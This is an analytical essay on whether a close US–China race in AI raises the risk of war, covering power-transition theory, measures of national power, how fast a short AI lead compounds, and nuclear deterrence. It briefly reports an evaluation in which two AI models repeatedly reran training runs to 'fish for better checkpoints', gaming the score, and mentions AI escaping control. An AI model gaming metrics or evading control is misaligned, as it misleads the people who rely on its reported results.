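Most of these studies measure a country's power with the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. This is the average of the country's share of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. The index gives a lot of weight to industrial mass and very little to technology, so it put China ahead of the United States in the 1990s, when China's economy was still a small fraction of America's. China now makes more than half of the world's steel, and the United States makes about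 4 percent.

Michael Beckley, who doubts that China is overtaking the United States, thinks most such measures wrongly count a country's gross resources without subtracting what it must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. In the nineteenth century, China had one of the largest economies but lost repeatedly to Britain. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Beckley proposes measuring net resources, which are what remains after that spending. As a rough substitute, he multiplies a country's total output by its output per person, which lowers the scores of large, poor countries. He finds that this predicts the winners of past conflicts better than output or CINC does. Another recent measure, surplus domestic product, subtracts the cost of bare subsistence from output.

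Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel (2019) estimated the weights from data. They trained a set of machine-learning models to use the six components of CINC to predict who had won past disputes. The result for any two countries is the probability that each would win, the quantity p in Powell's models. They also found that the usual ratio of CINC scores, which much of the older literature on parity relies on, predicted outcomes barely better than always guessing a stalemate, the most common outcome.

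According to *The Balance of Power and War*, these measures correlate strongly across all countries, so the choice among them rarely changes a study's results much. It can still make a large difference when comparing one particular pair of countries. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for output and military spending in 2024.

| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States |
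|---|---|
| CINC (2012) | about 160 |
| Output at local prices (2024) | about 130 |
| Output at market exchange rates (2024) | 64 |
| Output times output per person, at local prices (2024) | about 40 |
| Military spending (2024) | 31 |

None of these five measures puts China in the usual range for parity, 80 to 120 percent of the U.S. level. On the first two, China has overtaken the United States without a war, and a researcher who trusted them could add a peaceful overtaking to Organski and Kugler's table. On the other three, China is still below parity. Calculated at market exchange rates, Beckley's substitute would put China at only about 10 percent.

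Even a single correct measure of power might not help, since leaders act on the power they perceive. Wayman cites a 1970 study in which people in Canada and Latin America judged the power of various countries. National output and military spending both predicted their answers well. The United States still leads China on both measures at market exchange rates, which may be partly why so few people were alarmed when China overtook it on the CINC index in the 1990s.

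### Has great-power rivalry become less violent?

All but the last few decades of this record come from a world in which great powers often fought each other. He et al., who include the political scientist T. V. Paul, argue that great powers have become much less willing to fight, for three reasons. First, nuclear weapons deter them. Second, other military technology now favors the defender, so a quick victory is unlikely, as Russia discovered in Ukraine. Third, smaller countries have become more independent and are reluctant to line up behind a great power. Rival powers therefore compete through tariffs, export controls, sabotage and proxy wars. He et al. do not rule out a regional war over Taiwan, even one involving both the United States and China, but they think it unlikely to grow into an all-out war between the two.

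Their main example of a peaceful change in the distribution of power is the end of the Cold War. This is weak evidence about parity, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and power was becoming less equal. China's overtaking of Russia at about the same time is more relevant. Both countries had nuclear weapons and they had fought over their long border, yet they settled most of it by treaty. Even so, China overtook Russia in large part because Russia had collapsed.

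The historical record gives some support to the idea that wars between great powers have become less frequent. From 1815 to 1953, great powers fought each other in about eight wars, from the Crimea to Korea, or one every 17 years. At that rate, a 73-year run without one, like the run since 1953, would happen only 1 or 2 percent of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence for change because it starts counting just after a war and assumes that wars occur independently. Aaron Clauset, who studied the sizes and dates of all wars between states since 1823, concluded in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before anyone could distinguish it statistically from a long lull.

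He and colleagues also complicate the idea of a dissatisfied challenger. They describe the United States as increasingly revisionist, citing its tariffs and its withdrawals from bodies such as the World Health Organization, while China often defends existing institutions. However, China's military build-up could mark it as the state that wants change under Lemke and Werner's test. If both are right, each government is dissatisfied with a different part of the order, and the older studies had no category for this.

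According to He and colleagues, technology could reverse the trend they describe if it gave only one power or coalition a "foolproof offensive capability." They think this is unlikely soon because advanced technologies spread so fast, and the short gap between American and Chinese models supports their view. But the leaders of 1914 believed that attack had the advantage when defense was in fact stronger, and leaders could easily repeat that mistake with untested AI weapons.

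### What this means for an AI near-tie

These studies measured national power rather than technology, so none of them found that rivals with similar technology are more likely to fight. If near-parity in AI left the balance of national power unchanged, the case would count as either preponderance or parity without overtaking, and Organski and Kugler recorded no wars in either category.

The studies of pairs do give some reason to worry if AI causes one country to overtake the other in national power. The evidence is moderate at best, and the rate of five wars in ten is not a reliable guide to the present, since those ten cases come from a different period and share several wars. It is also unclear whether overtaking itself was dangerous in those cases or just coincided with a fast shift in power, as bargaining theorists would suspect. Germany's rise before 1914 took decades, and the table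 does not separate slow overtakings from quick ones.

An AI takeoff could also be too quick for this kind of data to capture. Singer and his colleagues took measurements every five years, and CINC is an annual figure. If one country pulled ahead in March and the other caught up in October, the yearly numbers might show no change, though each government could have feared the other in the months between.

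Further study of great-power history will not settle whether parity leads to war. Suppose that war follows 10 percent of the time when neither state overtakes the other and 30 percent of the time when one does. A researcher would need about 60 independent cases of each to have a good chance of detecting even that large a difference, and there have been far fewer among the modern great powers. Lemke's regional cases help, but they are less like the United States and China.

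Evidence about what leaders expected would be more useful. Records of their deliberations could show whether governments that came close to war were reacting to the current balance of power or to a shift they expected, and how far ahead they were looking. There is also no measurement of how much a given lead in AI changes the probability of winning a war. Carroll and Kenkel's method cannot provide one because they trained their models on past conflicts, in which no country had such a lead.

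## Would a lead of a few months in AI become a lead in power?

Chinese models trail American ones by a few months. How much that matters depends on how far AI improves in those months, and on whether the leading country can turn better AI into a stronger economy or military.

### What a fixed lag is worth

Suppose two countries follow the same path and their AI doubles in capability every T months. A country with a lead of L months has gone through L/T more doublings than its rival, so it is 2<sup>L/T</sup> times as capable. For a lead of six months, that gives:

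| Doubling time (T) | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

These figures are only an illustration, because there is no agreed unit of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, that length doubled every seven months in METR's original estimate and about every three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025. With a six-month lead, a model could complete tasks 1.8 times as long at the slower rate and 3.3 times as long at the faster one.

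A lead can also be measured in effective compute, which counts an improvement in software as if it were extra computing power. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), cites an estimate that better software alone has recently doubled effective compute about every six months. If AI took over the research, the doubling time might shorten to one or two months. A six-month lead would then mean eight to 64 times as much effective compute, rather than twice as much.

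The gap stays that large only while progress stays fast. Suppose AI takes over research in the leading country, doubles in capability every month for a year, and then hits a limit. The follower goes through the same year six months later. If both had been doubling once a year until then, the leader is more than four times as capable for about 14 months, and 64 times as capable for six of them. Then the follower catches up completely. A shorter takeoff gives the leader a smaller advantage and less time to use it. If the takeoff lasts only three months, the advantage never reaches a factor of ten, and it exceeds four for little more than five months.

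The two countries might also improve at different rates. If the leader doubles its capability every three months and the follower, with fewer chips, every four months, the ratio between their capabilities starts at the initial lead and doubles each year. Espionage and distillation, by contrast, shorten the follower's lag.

### How fast AI is improving

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the figures for METR, covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A developer six months behind on this curve would have trailed by 0.011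 in loss before the change and by 0.078 after it.

The jump may be a one-off, and less than a year of data is too little to rule that out. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once, using spare computing power.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), on the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports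 that the break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader indices of capability. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output.

Progress on the broader measures did speed up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each got a single boost from reasoning at different times, and that the frontier did not accelerate twice. In its account, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. A single boost of that size would cut a doubling time of 12 months to six, which is still far from one month.

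A doubling time of one month would probably require AI to do most AI research without people. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of this ability. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a training method. It compared their methods with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

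This is good evidence that those two models could not replace AI researchers, but it covers only one invention, and both models have been superseded. Owen and Bye could not repeat the test fairly with newer models because their training data probably included the paper. Even so, the newer models did not fully match the original method, so they had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one. Owen and Bye also call recent progress exceptionally fast.

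AI can speed up research long before it can automate it fully. Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought estimates in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. He expects full automation sooner than he used to but considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", partly because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. Some new methods also help only in very large training runs, though Davidson thinks this would slow progress only slightly (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

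A doubling time of three to 12 months therefore fits most of the current evidence, depending on the unit. A doubling time of a month or less is a forecast for the period after AI takes over the research.

### Five ways AI could change the balance of power

A better model gives a country power only when it is used. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what the United States and China could do with it. Stokes mainly cautions that AGI would have to perform specific, valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that it will sometimes fail to do so. He lists five ways AGI could shift the balance of power, none of which is certain to favor the country in the lead.

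- *Economic growth and productive capacity.* AI could design products, run factories and do office work, which would raise the output that pays for armed forces. But a country that can design a new engine in an afternoon still has to build the plant that makes it.
- *Influence over information.* If people around the world relied on one country's AI for news and advice, that country could shape what they believed. Other governments can block foreign systems, however, and China already keeps American chatbots out.
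- *New military capabilities.* Hacking tools are software, so an army could use them within weeks. Aircraft take much longer. The F-35 fighter entered service in 2015, 14 years after Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop it.
- *Misalignment or loss of control.* A country could lose power by building AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Its rival would not necessarily gain, since such a system might not stay within one country's borders.
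- *Political effects.* Mass unemployment, or a fight over who gets the profits, could weaken a government from within. The follower would face the same trouble a few months later, unless it learned from the leader's mistakes.

Two of these five could weaken the leader, so being first is not always an advantage. If the first country to automate its economy goes through two years of unrest, being six months behind might help.

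CNAS also divides the arrival of AGI into four phases. First, both countries are pursuing AGI; then one is close to it; then only one has it; and finally both do. In a near-tie, the third phase would last only months. It might be shorter still if the follower copied the leader's technology, and CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first. The phases might also blur together, and then neither government would know when the third had begun.

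An employer may not be able to use a model as a worker even if it does well on tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Models will get better at such work, but this result suggests a lead on the index is a poor guide to a lead in useful labor.

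### Ding's case for slow diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that invents a technology often gains less from it than the country that spreads it most widely. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) compares three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, the most advanced industry of the time, but the United States rose further because its machine tools spread through many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely through the American economy.

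Ding's account suggests that a six-month lead in AI is almost irrelevant. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York. Their share took another 20 years to pass half. Owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit, because the machines had been arranged around a single steam engine. *National Power After AI*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly describes industrialization as a change that came in waves over decades.

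Ding expects armed forces to change slowly too. In a 2023 article, he and Allan Dafoe argue that technologies as general as electricity affect nearly everything a military does, but only after a delay. They also argue that such technologies favor countries with a strong civilian industry.

Ding's argument also implies that the follower's prospects depend on how well it uses AI. If AI capability doubles every 12 months, a country six months behind has models about 70 percent as capable as the leader's. If it put them to work in 50 percent more factories than the leader did, it could get slightly more from AI in total. China has some advantages in putting AI to work. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and installs over half of the world's new industrial robots. But Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at developing it, so these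 advantages may not be enough.

History may be a poor guide here, because AI can help people adopt it. A factory owner in 1900 had to find an engineer who understood electric motors, but one with AGI could ask the AGI for help. People can also start using a new model on the day it comes out. The remaining delays would mostly be physical and legal, such as waiting for grid connections, building permits and weapons tests.

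### Davidson's case that one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson (2025) argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that a country could come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, by growing faster than everyone else. With AGI and robots, a country could spend its output on building more workers, who would produce more output, so growth would accelerate.

He uses the same formula as he does for models. If one economy is 50 percent larger than another and both grow by 3 percent a year, the smaller one is 14 years behind. As long as growth is steady, the larger economy stays 50 percent larger. But suppose both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years. The 14-year gap then equals seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

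The lag in this example comes from the size of the two economies, not from who built AGI first. A six-month lead on the same path would amount to a factor of only 1.2. It is also hard to say which country is ahead on Davidson's path, because different measures of output put different countries ahead.

One objection Davidson considers is that trade makes countries grow together, so a country could outgrow the rest only if it had more than half of world output, alone or with its allies. He thinks AI could raise the United States above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. A similar rise in output relative to the rest of the world would take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 70 percent, and China from a fifth to two-thirds.

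Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader most convincing. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by selling their services abroad. But American AI would then teach German workers, for example, to build advanced robots in German factories, and Germany would have the robots. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that enrich its own companies, which Davidson thinks would take a very large and well-coordinated effort.

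In the comments on Davidson's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replies that copying by humans would be too slow. If AI made one country's progress 100 times as fast, its rival's engineers would still need months to take a new product apart, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answers that the rivals would also have AI, only six months behind the leader's. He concedes that in a very fast takeoff those six months could mean a millionfold gap in effective compute (a doubling about every nine days). But he thinks that once software progress slowed, the follower would soon have nearly equal AI and might have years of industrial growth in which to catch up. Kokotajlo expects that by then the leader's robot factories would be growing too fast for the follower to catch up.

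They disagree mainly about how soon industrial growth would speed up after software progress does. In the essay, Davidson estimates that machines and buildings would double about once a year after AGI, though he later came to think a faster pace was more plausible. At one doubling a year, a country with a six-month lead could have models 64 times as capable as its rival's but only 1.4 times the industry. RAND researchers forecast a much smaller effect, in which AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to economic growth. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, output would double about every 12 years, and a six-month lead would put a country about 3 percent ahead.

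Sytsma cites engineering estimates that a chip factory currently takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, and a data center 15 months to five and a half years. If the leader's model designed a new data center, a follower six months behind would have an equally good model before the leader finished building it.

Davidson's argument therefore depends on robots that can build more robots, and on enough energy to run them. On Earth that means a huge expansion of power supply. In the longer run he considers energy from space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the sun's remaining energy while it was ahead could keep its lead permanently, even after technology stopped advancing. He deliberately leaves out military action, including the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. In *Situational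 Awareness*, Aschenbrenner includes military power, and describes robot factories that produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But he too thinks the economic lead could take up to a decade to become overwhelming.

### A model of short leads

Sytsma put these arguments into a single economic model. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts three, six, 12 or 24 months and then fades. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions.

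In about a fifth of the runs the two economies converged again, and this share barely changed with the length of the initial advantage. A longer advantage mostly widened the gap in the runs where they diverged. When investment responded quickly, the leader reached 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 46 percent of runs after a three-month advantage, and in 62 percent after a 24-month advantage.

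These percentages mostly reflect the model's assumptions. One parameter sets whether a lead in AI quality compounds (positive values) or fades (negative values). Sytsma drew it at random from between −0.30 and 0.50, so five-eighths of the runs assumed that a lead compounds. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. People disagree about whether real AI progress works that way.

Even with self-reinforcing progress, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap. In this model, a short lead can set off a very large shift in power, but governments would have years to see it coming. That resembles the transitions Organski described more than a sudden shift over a few months. But the model covers only economic power, and a military advantage could arrive sooner.

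### When a lead looks like a sudden shift in power

The effect of a lead depends on how fast AI improves and how much power a country gets from better AI. The table below combines these factors for two countries that are equal except that one is six months ahead in AI. The table uses the earlier assumption that a country's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two countries' combined power.

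| Doubling time of AI capability | Each doubling adds 7 percent to power | Each doubling adds 19 percent | Each doubling adds 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 50 percent | 51 percent | 54 percent |
| 12 months | 51 percent | 52 percent | 59 percent |
| 3 months | 53 percent | 59 percent | 80 percent |
| 1 month | 60 percent | 74 percent | 98 percent |

If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, Powell's condition for a preventive war requires a shift from even odds to more than 75 percent. Only two of the 12 combinations exceed that, and a third comes close. All three require a doubling time of three months or less, and AI must add more than a little to power. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. A six-month lead produces a sudden shift only when AI progresses quickly and adds a lot to power.

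The leader also has to convert its lead into power before the follower catches up. A 14-month lead is long enough to break into a rival's networks or improve the targeting of existing missiles, but not to build a fleet. The most plausible sudden shift in power is therefore a military one that needs little new hardware. Hacking is the obvious candidate, and American models still have a clear lead in it. It is less clear what a nuclear-armed state could do with such an advantage over another, since the other side could still retaliate.

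The balance of power looks steadier under the other combinations, at least from one year to the next. With slow progress, a lead of a few months matters little, and over the decades the stronger country will probably be the one that puts AI to better use. With fast progress and weak conversion of AI into power, one country's models could become far better than the other's while the balance of power barely changed. Governments might still panic in that case, because they would see the models' test scores before they could see any effect on power.

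Better measurements of the speed of progress would help. Companies could report pretraining loss together with a measure that includes reinforcement learning, and they could include unreleased models. It would be especially useful to know whether software progress keeps accelerating when computing power is held constant, because that would be a sign of AI improving itself. Repeating Owen and Bye's test with new inventions would show how much of the research AI can do alone. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

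To judge whether a lead in AI is becoming a lead in power, Sytsma suggests tracking how fast countries deploy AI, how much they invest in hardware, and how much their models improve through use. The time it takes to double the number of robots or the supply of electricity would show whether industrial growth was starting to speed up along with software. The most direct evidence of a sudden shift in power would be how soon the armed forces first use a model after it is completed, but both governments have good reason to keep that secret.

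## Do nuclear weapons still deter when one side has far better AI?

A country with far better AI than its rival could still lose its cities in a nuclear war. If the United States and China both keep a secure second strike, neither can escape retaliation. Neither then has much to gain from an all-out war, whether the two are level in AI or one is far ahead, because in Powell's terms the war would destroy too much of what they were fighting over. The dispute between Organski and his critics would then matter mainly for smaller conflicts. But if AI let one country disarm the other, a lead in AI could decide the outcome of an all-out war.

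Fearon thinks AI will not undo nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, he starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point in the 1960s that a nuclear state can devastate its enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to deter an invasion, but now it does not. By the same reasoning, a country whose economy grew enormously because of AI still could not safely invade a nuclear rival.

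Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. If Beijing cared more about Taiwan than Washington did, better American AI would help Washington less than the size of its lead suggests.

### What a disarming strike would have to get right

To escape retaliation, a state would need to destroy or disable its rival's whole arsenal, or build a nearly perfect defense against whatever survived. The arsenal might include submarines, trucks that carry missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons, all of which the attacker would have to deal with at about the same time. Fearon counts thousands of uncertain steps in such an attack. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, there would be only a 37 percent chance that all of them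 worked. A real plan could succeed despite some failures, but it would fail if a loaded submarine were left at sea.

Nobody could rehearse such a strike either. Air traffic systems are also very complex, but their operators run them every day and fix what breaks. An AI system could produce better simulations of a nuclear strike, but its owners could not tell how good they were without real strikes to compare them with. This is the best part of Fearon's argument, because more intelligence does not supply the missing data.

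The defender can also make itself less predictable. If a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice before the order goes out. But this hides only the plan, and an AI system that can see a missile truck does not need to predict where it will go.

Fearon recommends guarding against hacking with much stricter air-gapping, which means cutting command systems off from outside networks. Some orders must still travel by radio, and he suggests protecting them with encryption and printed tables of random codes. Even a successful hack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them.

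A state can also get around missile defenses by delivering nuclear weapons some other way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American defenses. Most of these responses do not require advanced AI, so a state that lost the AI race could still use them. Fearon says he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he doubts nuclear weapons would be the main worry in that case.

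The worse retaliation would be, the more certain an attacker needs to be that a first strike will succeed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a break-even condition. Let π be the chance that the strike succeeds, V the value of success and D the damage if it fails. Without the fixed cost of attacking, a strike is worthwhile only if πV > (1 − π)D, or equivalently π > D/(V + D).

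| Damage from retaliation, compared with the value of success | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | more than 50 percent |
| 10 times as large | more than 91 percent |
| 100 times as large | more than 99 percent |
| 1,000 times as large | more than 99.9 percent |

The calculation assumes that waiting is safe, but a state that expects to lose its deterrent may doubt that. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also argues that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in an AGI race, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and face no second strike. This assumes that winning the race would neutralize the loser's nuclear weapons, which is the point in dispute, since the loser would still have those weapons on the day it lost.

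### Hiders and finders

In *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reached a conclusion close to Fearon's. They expanded on it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit whose podcast often covers AI risk. They see a contest between those hiding nuclear weapons and those trying to find them, and AI would help the finders. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. AI could search them and narrow down where a missile truck might be.

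Submarines are harder to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI might track some of them by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensors. But a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine could still lose many of its cities.

The hiders would respond, often cheaply. They could put netting over roads, build decoy trucks, jam sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater. According to Fearon, the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that merging so much sensor data into one reliable picture may be computationally intractable, meaning that even a very powerful computer could not do it in any useful time. The hiders can make the problem harder by adding decoys, and can use AI to design them.

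Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, and he is right to hesitate, because a problem can be intractable in general and still have good approximate solutions in most practical cases. However, approximate locations for the submarines are not much use to an attacker that needs to be 99 percent sure where they are.

AI might also help an attacker disable the command systems that carry the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way to do this, though he finds their chances of success hard to assess. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 meters underground. Even destroying a country's command network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a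 system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

These precautions also make accidents more likely. A government that fears for its command network may let junior officers launch weapons, and one that fears for its missile trucks may drive them faster. Horowitz (2026) argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. If AI made governments less sure of their own forces, it could therefore make nuclear war more likely without making a disarming strike possible.

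### How a large AI lead could break deterrence

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the high cost of countering nuclear arsenals has protected them more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The country with the best AI could then afford several huge projects at once, such as tracking submarines with satellites and underwater drones, and building a large missile defense in orbit.

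Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold figure comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and overhead, which AI could largely automate, make up about half of one company's costs and about 70 percent of the other's. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold cut, manufacturing costs would also have to fall by 70 to 80 percent. They would fall somewhat, because the price of a specialized part often reflects engineering and testing more than materials. But Pimpale's view that a tenfold cut is possible without better robots looks optimistic.

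It might not be enough, either. In Pimpale's example, missile defense becomes worthwhile when an interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredth of the earlier price. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor's price down to that of the missile. The example also assumes that the other side's costs stay the same. In a near-tie, the follower would have equally good AI within months, long before the leader finished its satellites and interceptors.

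Pimpale is more persuasive about partial gains, because improvements in first strikes and missile defense multiply each other's effects. Suppose a state has 600 warheads, roughly China's total by outside estimates. If a first strike destroys 70 percent of them and missile defense stops 20 percent of the rest, 144 get through. If AI raises those figures to 90 and 80 percent, only 12 get through, even though neither the strike nor the defense is close to perfect.

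Strategists disagree about whether that difference matters. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think a dozen warheads would deter nearly as well as a hundred, since either would be a catastrophe, but the US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20 and has planned its forces to limit the damage. Under the break-even condition, an attacker facing retaliation that would do 100 times as much damage as success is worth must be 99 percent certain of succeeding. If better defenses cut the damage to ten times the value of success, the attacker must still be 91 percent certain, which is very high for an operation nobody can test. Better defenses might matter more in a crisis, where a government that expected to lose fewer cities could accept a greater risk of war.

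Faster research could also make missile submarines easier to find. Researchers at OpenAI describe a scenario, meant for planning and not as a forecast, in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. A decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, and the newest American missile submarines would be out of date before the last of the 12 went on its first patrol.

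Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence depends on whether AI advances faster than the threatened state can adapt. They accept that a fast takeoff in AI could create a dangerous period before that state catches up. A milder version occurred from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy could track Soviet submarines better than most people realized, though never well enough for a disarming strike. A government considering such a strike would also need time to test new AI, rewrite its plans and persuade a president to risk the country on it.

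In a near-tie, AI is most likely to threaten a rival's second-strike capability through software for analysis and hacking, which a country could put to use during a lead of a few months. The rival might also not notice that the United States had become much better at analyzing intelligence it already collected, whereas thousands of new satellites or interceptors would be noticed and the rival could start to respond.

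### How likely is a decisive advantage?

People disagree about whether sole possession of superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, largely because they disagree about whether nuclear weapons would still deter a country with superintelligence. Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects the military lead to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Oscar Delaney puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 50 percent in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*. Only one of the several routes he mentions requires undermining a rival's second strike. Such a country might also outgrow the rest of the world or invent new weapons.

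A commenter on Delaney's essay, who had looked into the question for some time, puts the chance below 10 percent. The commenter thinks that few of the proposed capabilities would reliably eliminate a second-strike capability, that defenses against drone swarms are possible, and that outdoing the best human hackers seems very hard. The point about hackers is much less convincing now, given how well the best models exploit real flaws in browser software, but the other points still stand.

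*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, which concludes that sole possession is unlikely to bring a decisive advantage because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold. Delaney's figure and the commenter's are personal judgments, and readers cannot yet check Coates's reasoning, so a wide range of estimates remains defensible.

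All three estimates assume that one country has superintelligence and the other does not. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that reaching superintelligence a week early would not bring supremacy. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power. Some scholars also expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). If sole possession that lasted long enough had a 50 percent chance of bringing a decisive advantage, and the chance of it lasting that long were only 20 percent, the overall chance would be 10 percent.

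### Does nuclear parity keep the peace?

More basically, power-transition theorists question whether two nuclear arsenals keep the peace even when neither side can disarm the other. Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, contrast this view with classical deterrence theory, which goes back to Bernard Brodie in 1946. In the classical theory, no government will start a war if it expects damage above its limit. Once each side can inflict more than the other's limit, neither attacks, so nuclear parity leads to peace even though conventional parity may lead to war.

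Kugler and Zagare reply that leaders have always decided whether to go to war by weighing net gains, and that nuclear weapons raise the stakes without changing the calculation. A challenger at parity can still hope to come out ahead, and both sides can still fear losing more by compromising than by fighting. Nuclear parity therefore allows either peace or war. As evidence that leaders care about small advantages, Kugler and Zagare note that every American president from Kennedy onward worried about a "missile gap" or something like it.

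Kugler and Zagare also ask why the Soviet Union did not attack China while China's arsenal was small. The two were bitter enemies, and the classical theory implies that the stronger state was free to strike, so Kugler and Zagare think the theory's supporters can explain the peace only by luck. Power-transition theory instead holds that a much stronger state has little need to fight.

The Soviet case has other explanations, including the prospect of a long war against a country with more than three times the Soviet population. When presidents worried about missile gaps, they bought more missiles and did not start a war. Even a leader who counts only net gains should expect few from a war that destroys most of both countries' cities. Kugler and Zagare are right, though, that decades of peace do not prove the classical theory. Before 1914, people could likewise have credited alliances and the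 balance of power with keeping the peace. The Soviet Union also never overtook the United States, so the Cold War did not test whether two nuclear powers can stay at peace while one overtakes the other as the world's strongest.

If AI were to take away China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, classical theorists would expect a dangerous period, because nothing would restrain the United States except its own choice. But Kugler and Zagare would expect China to give way without a war, as weak states usually do when they face much stronger ones.

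### Smaller wars between nuclear powers

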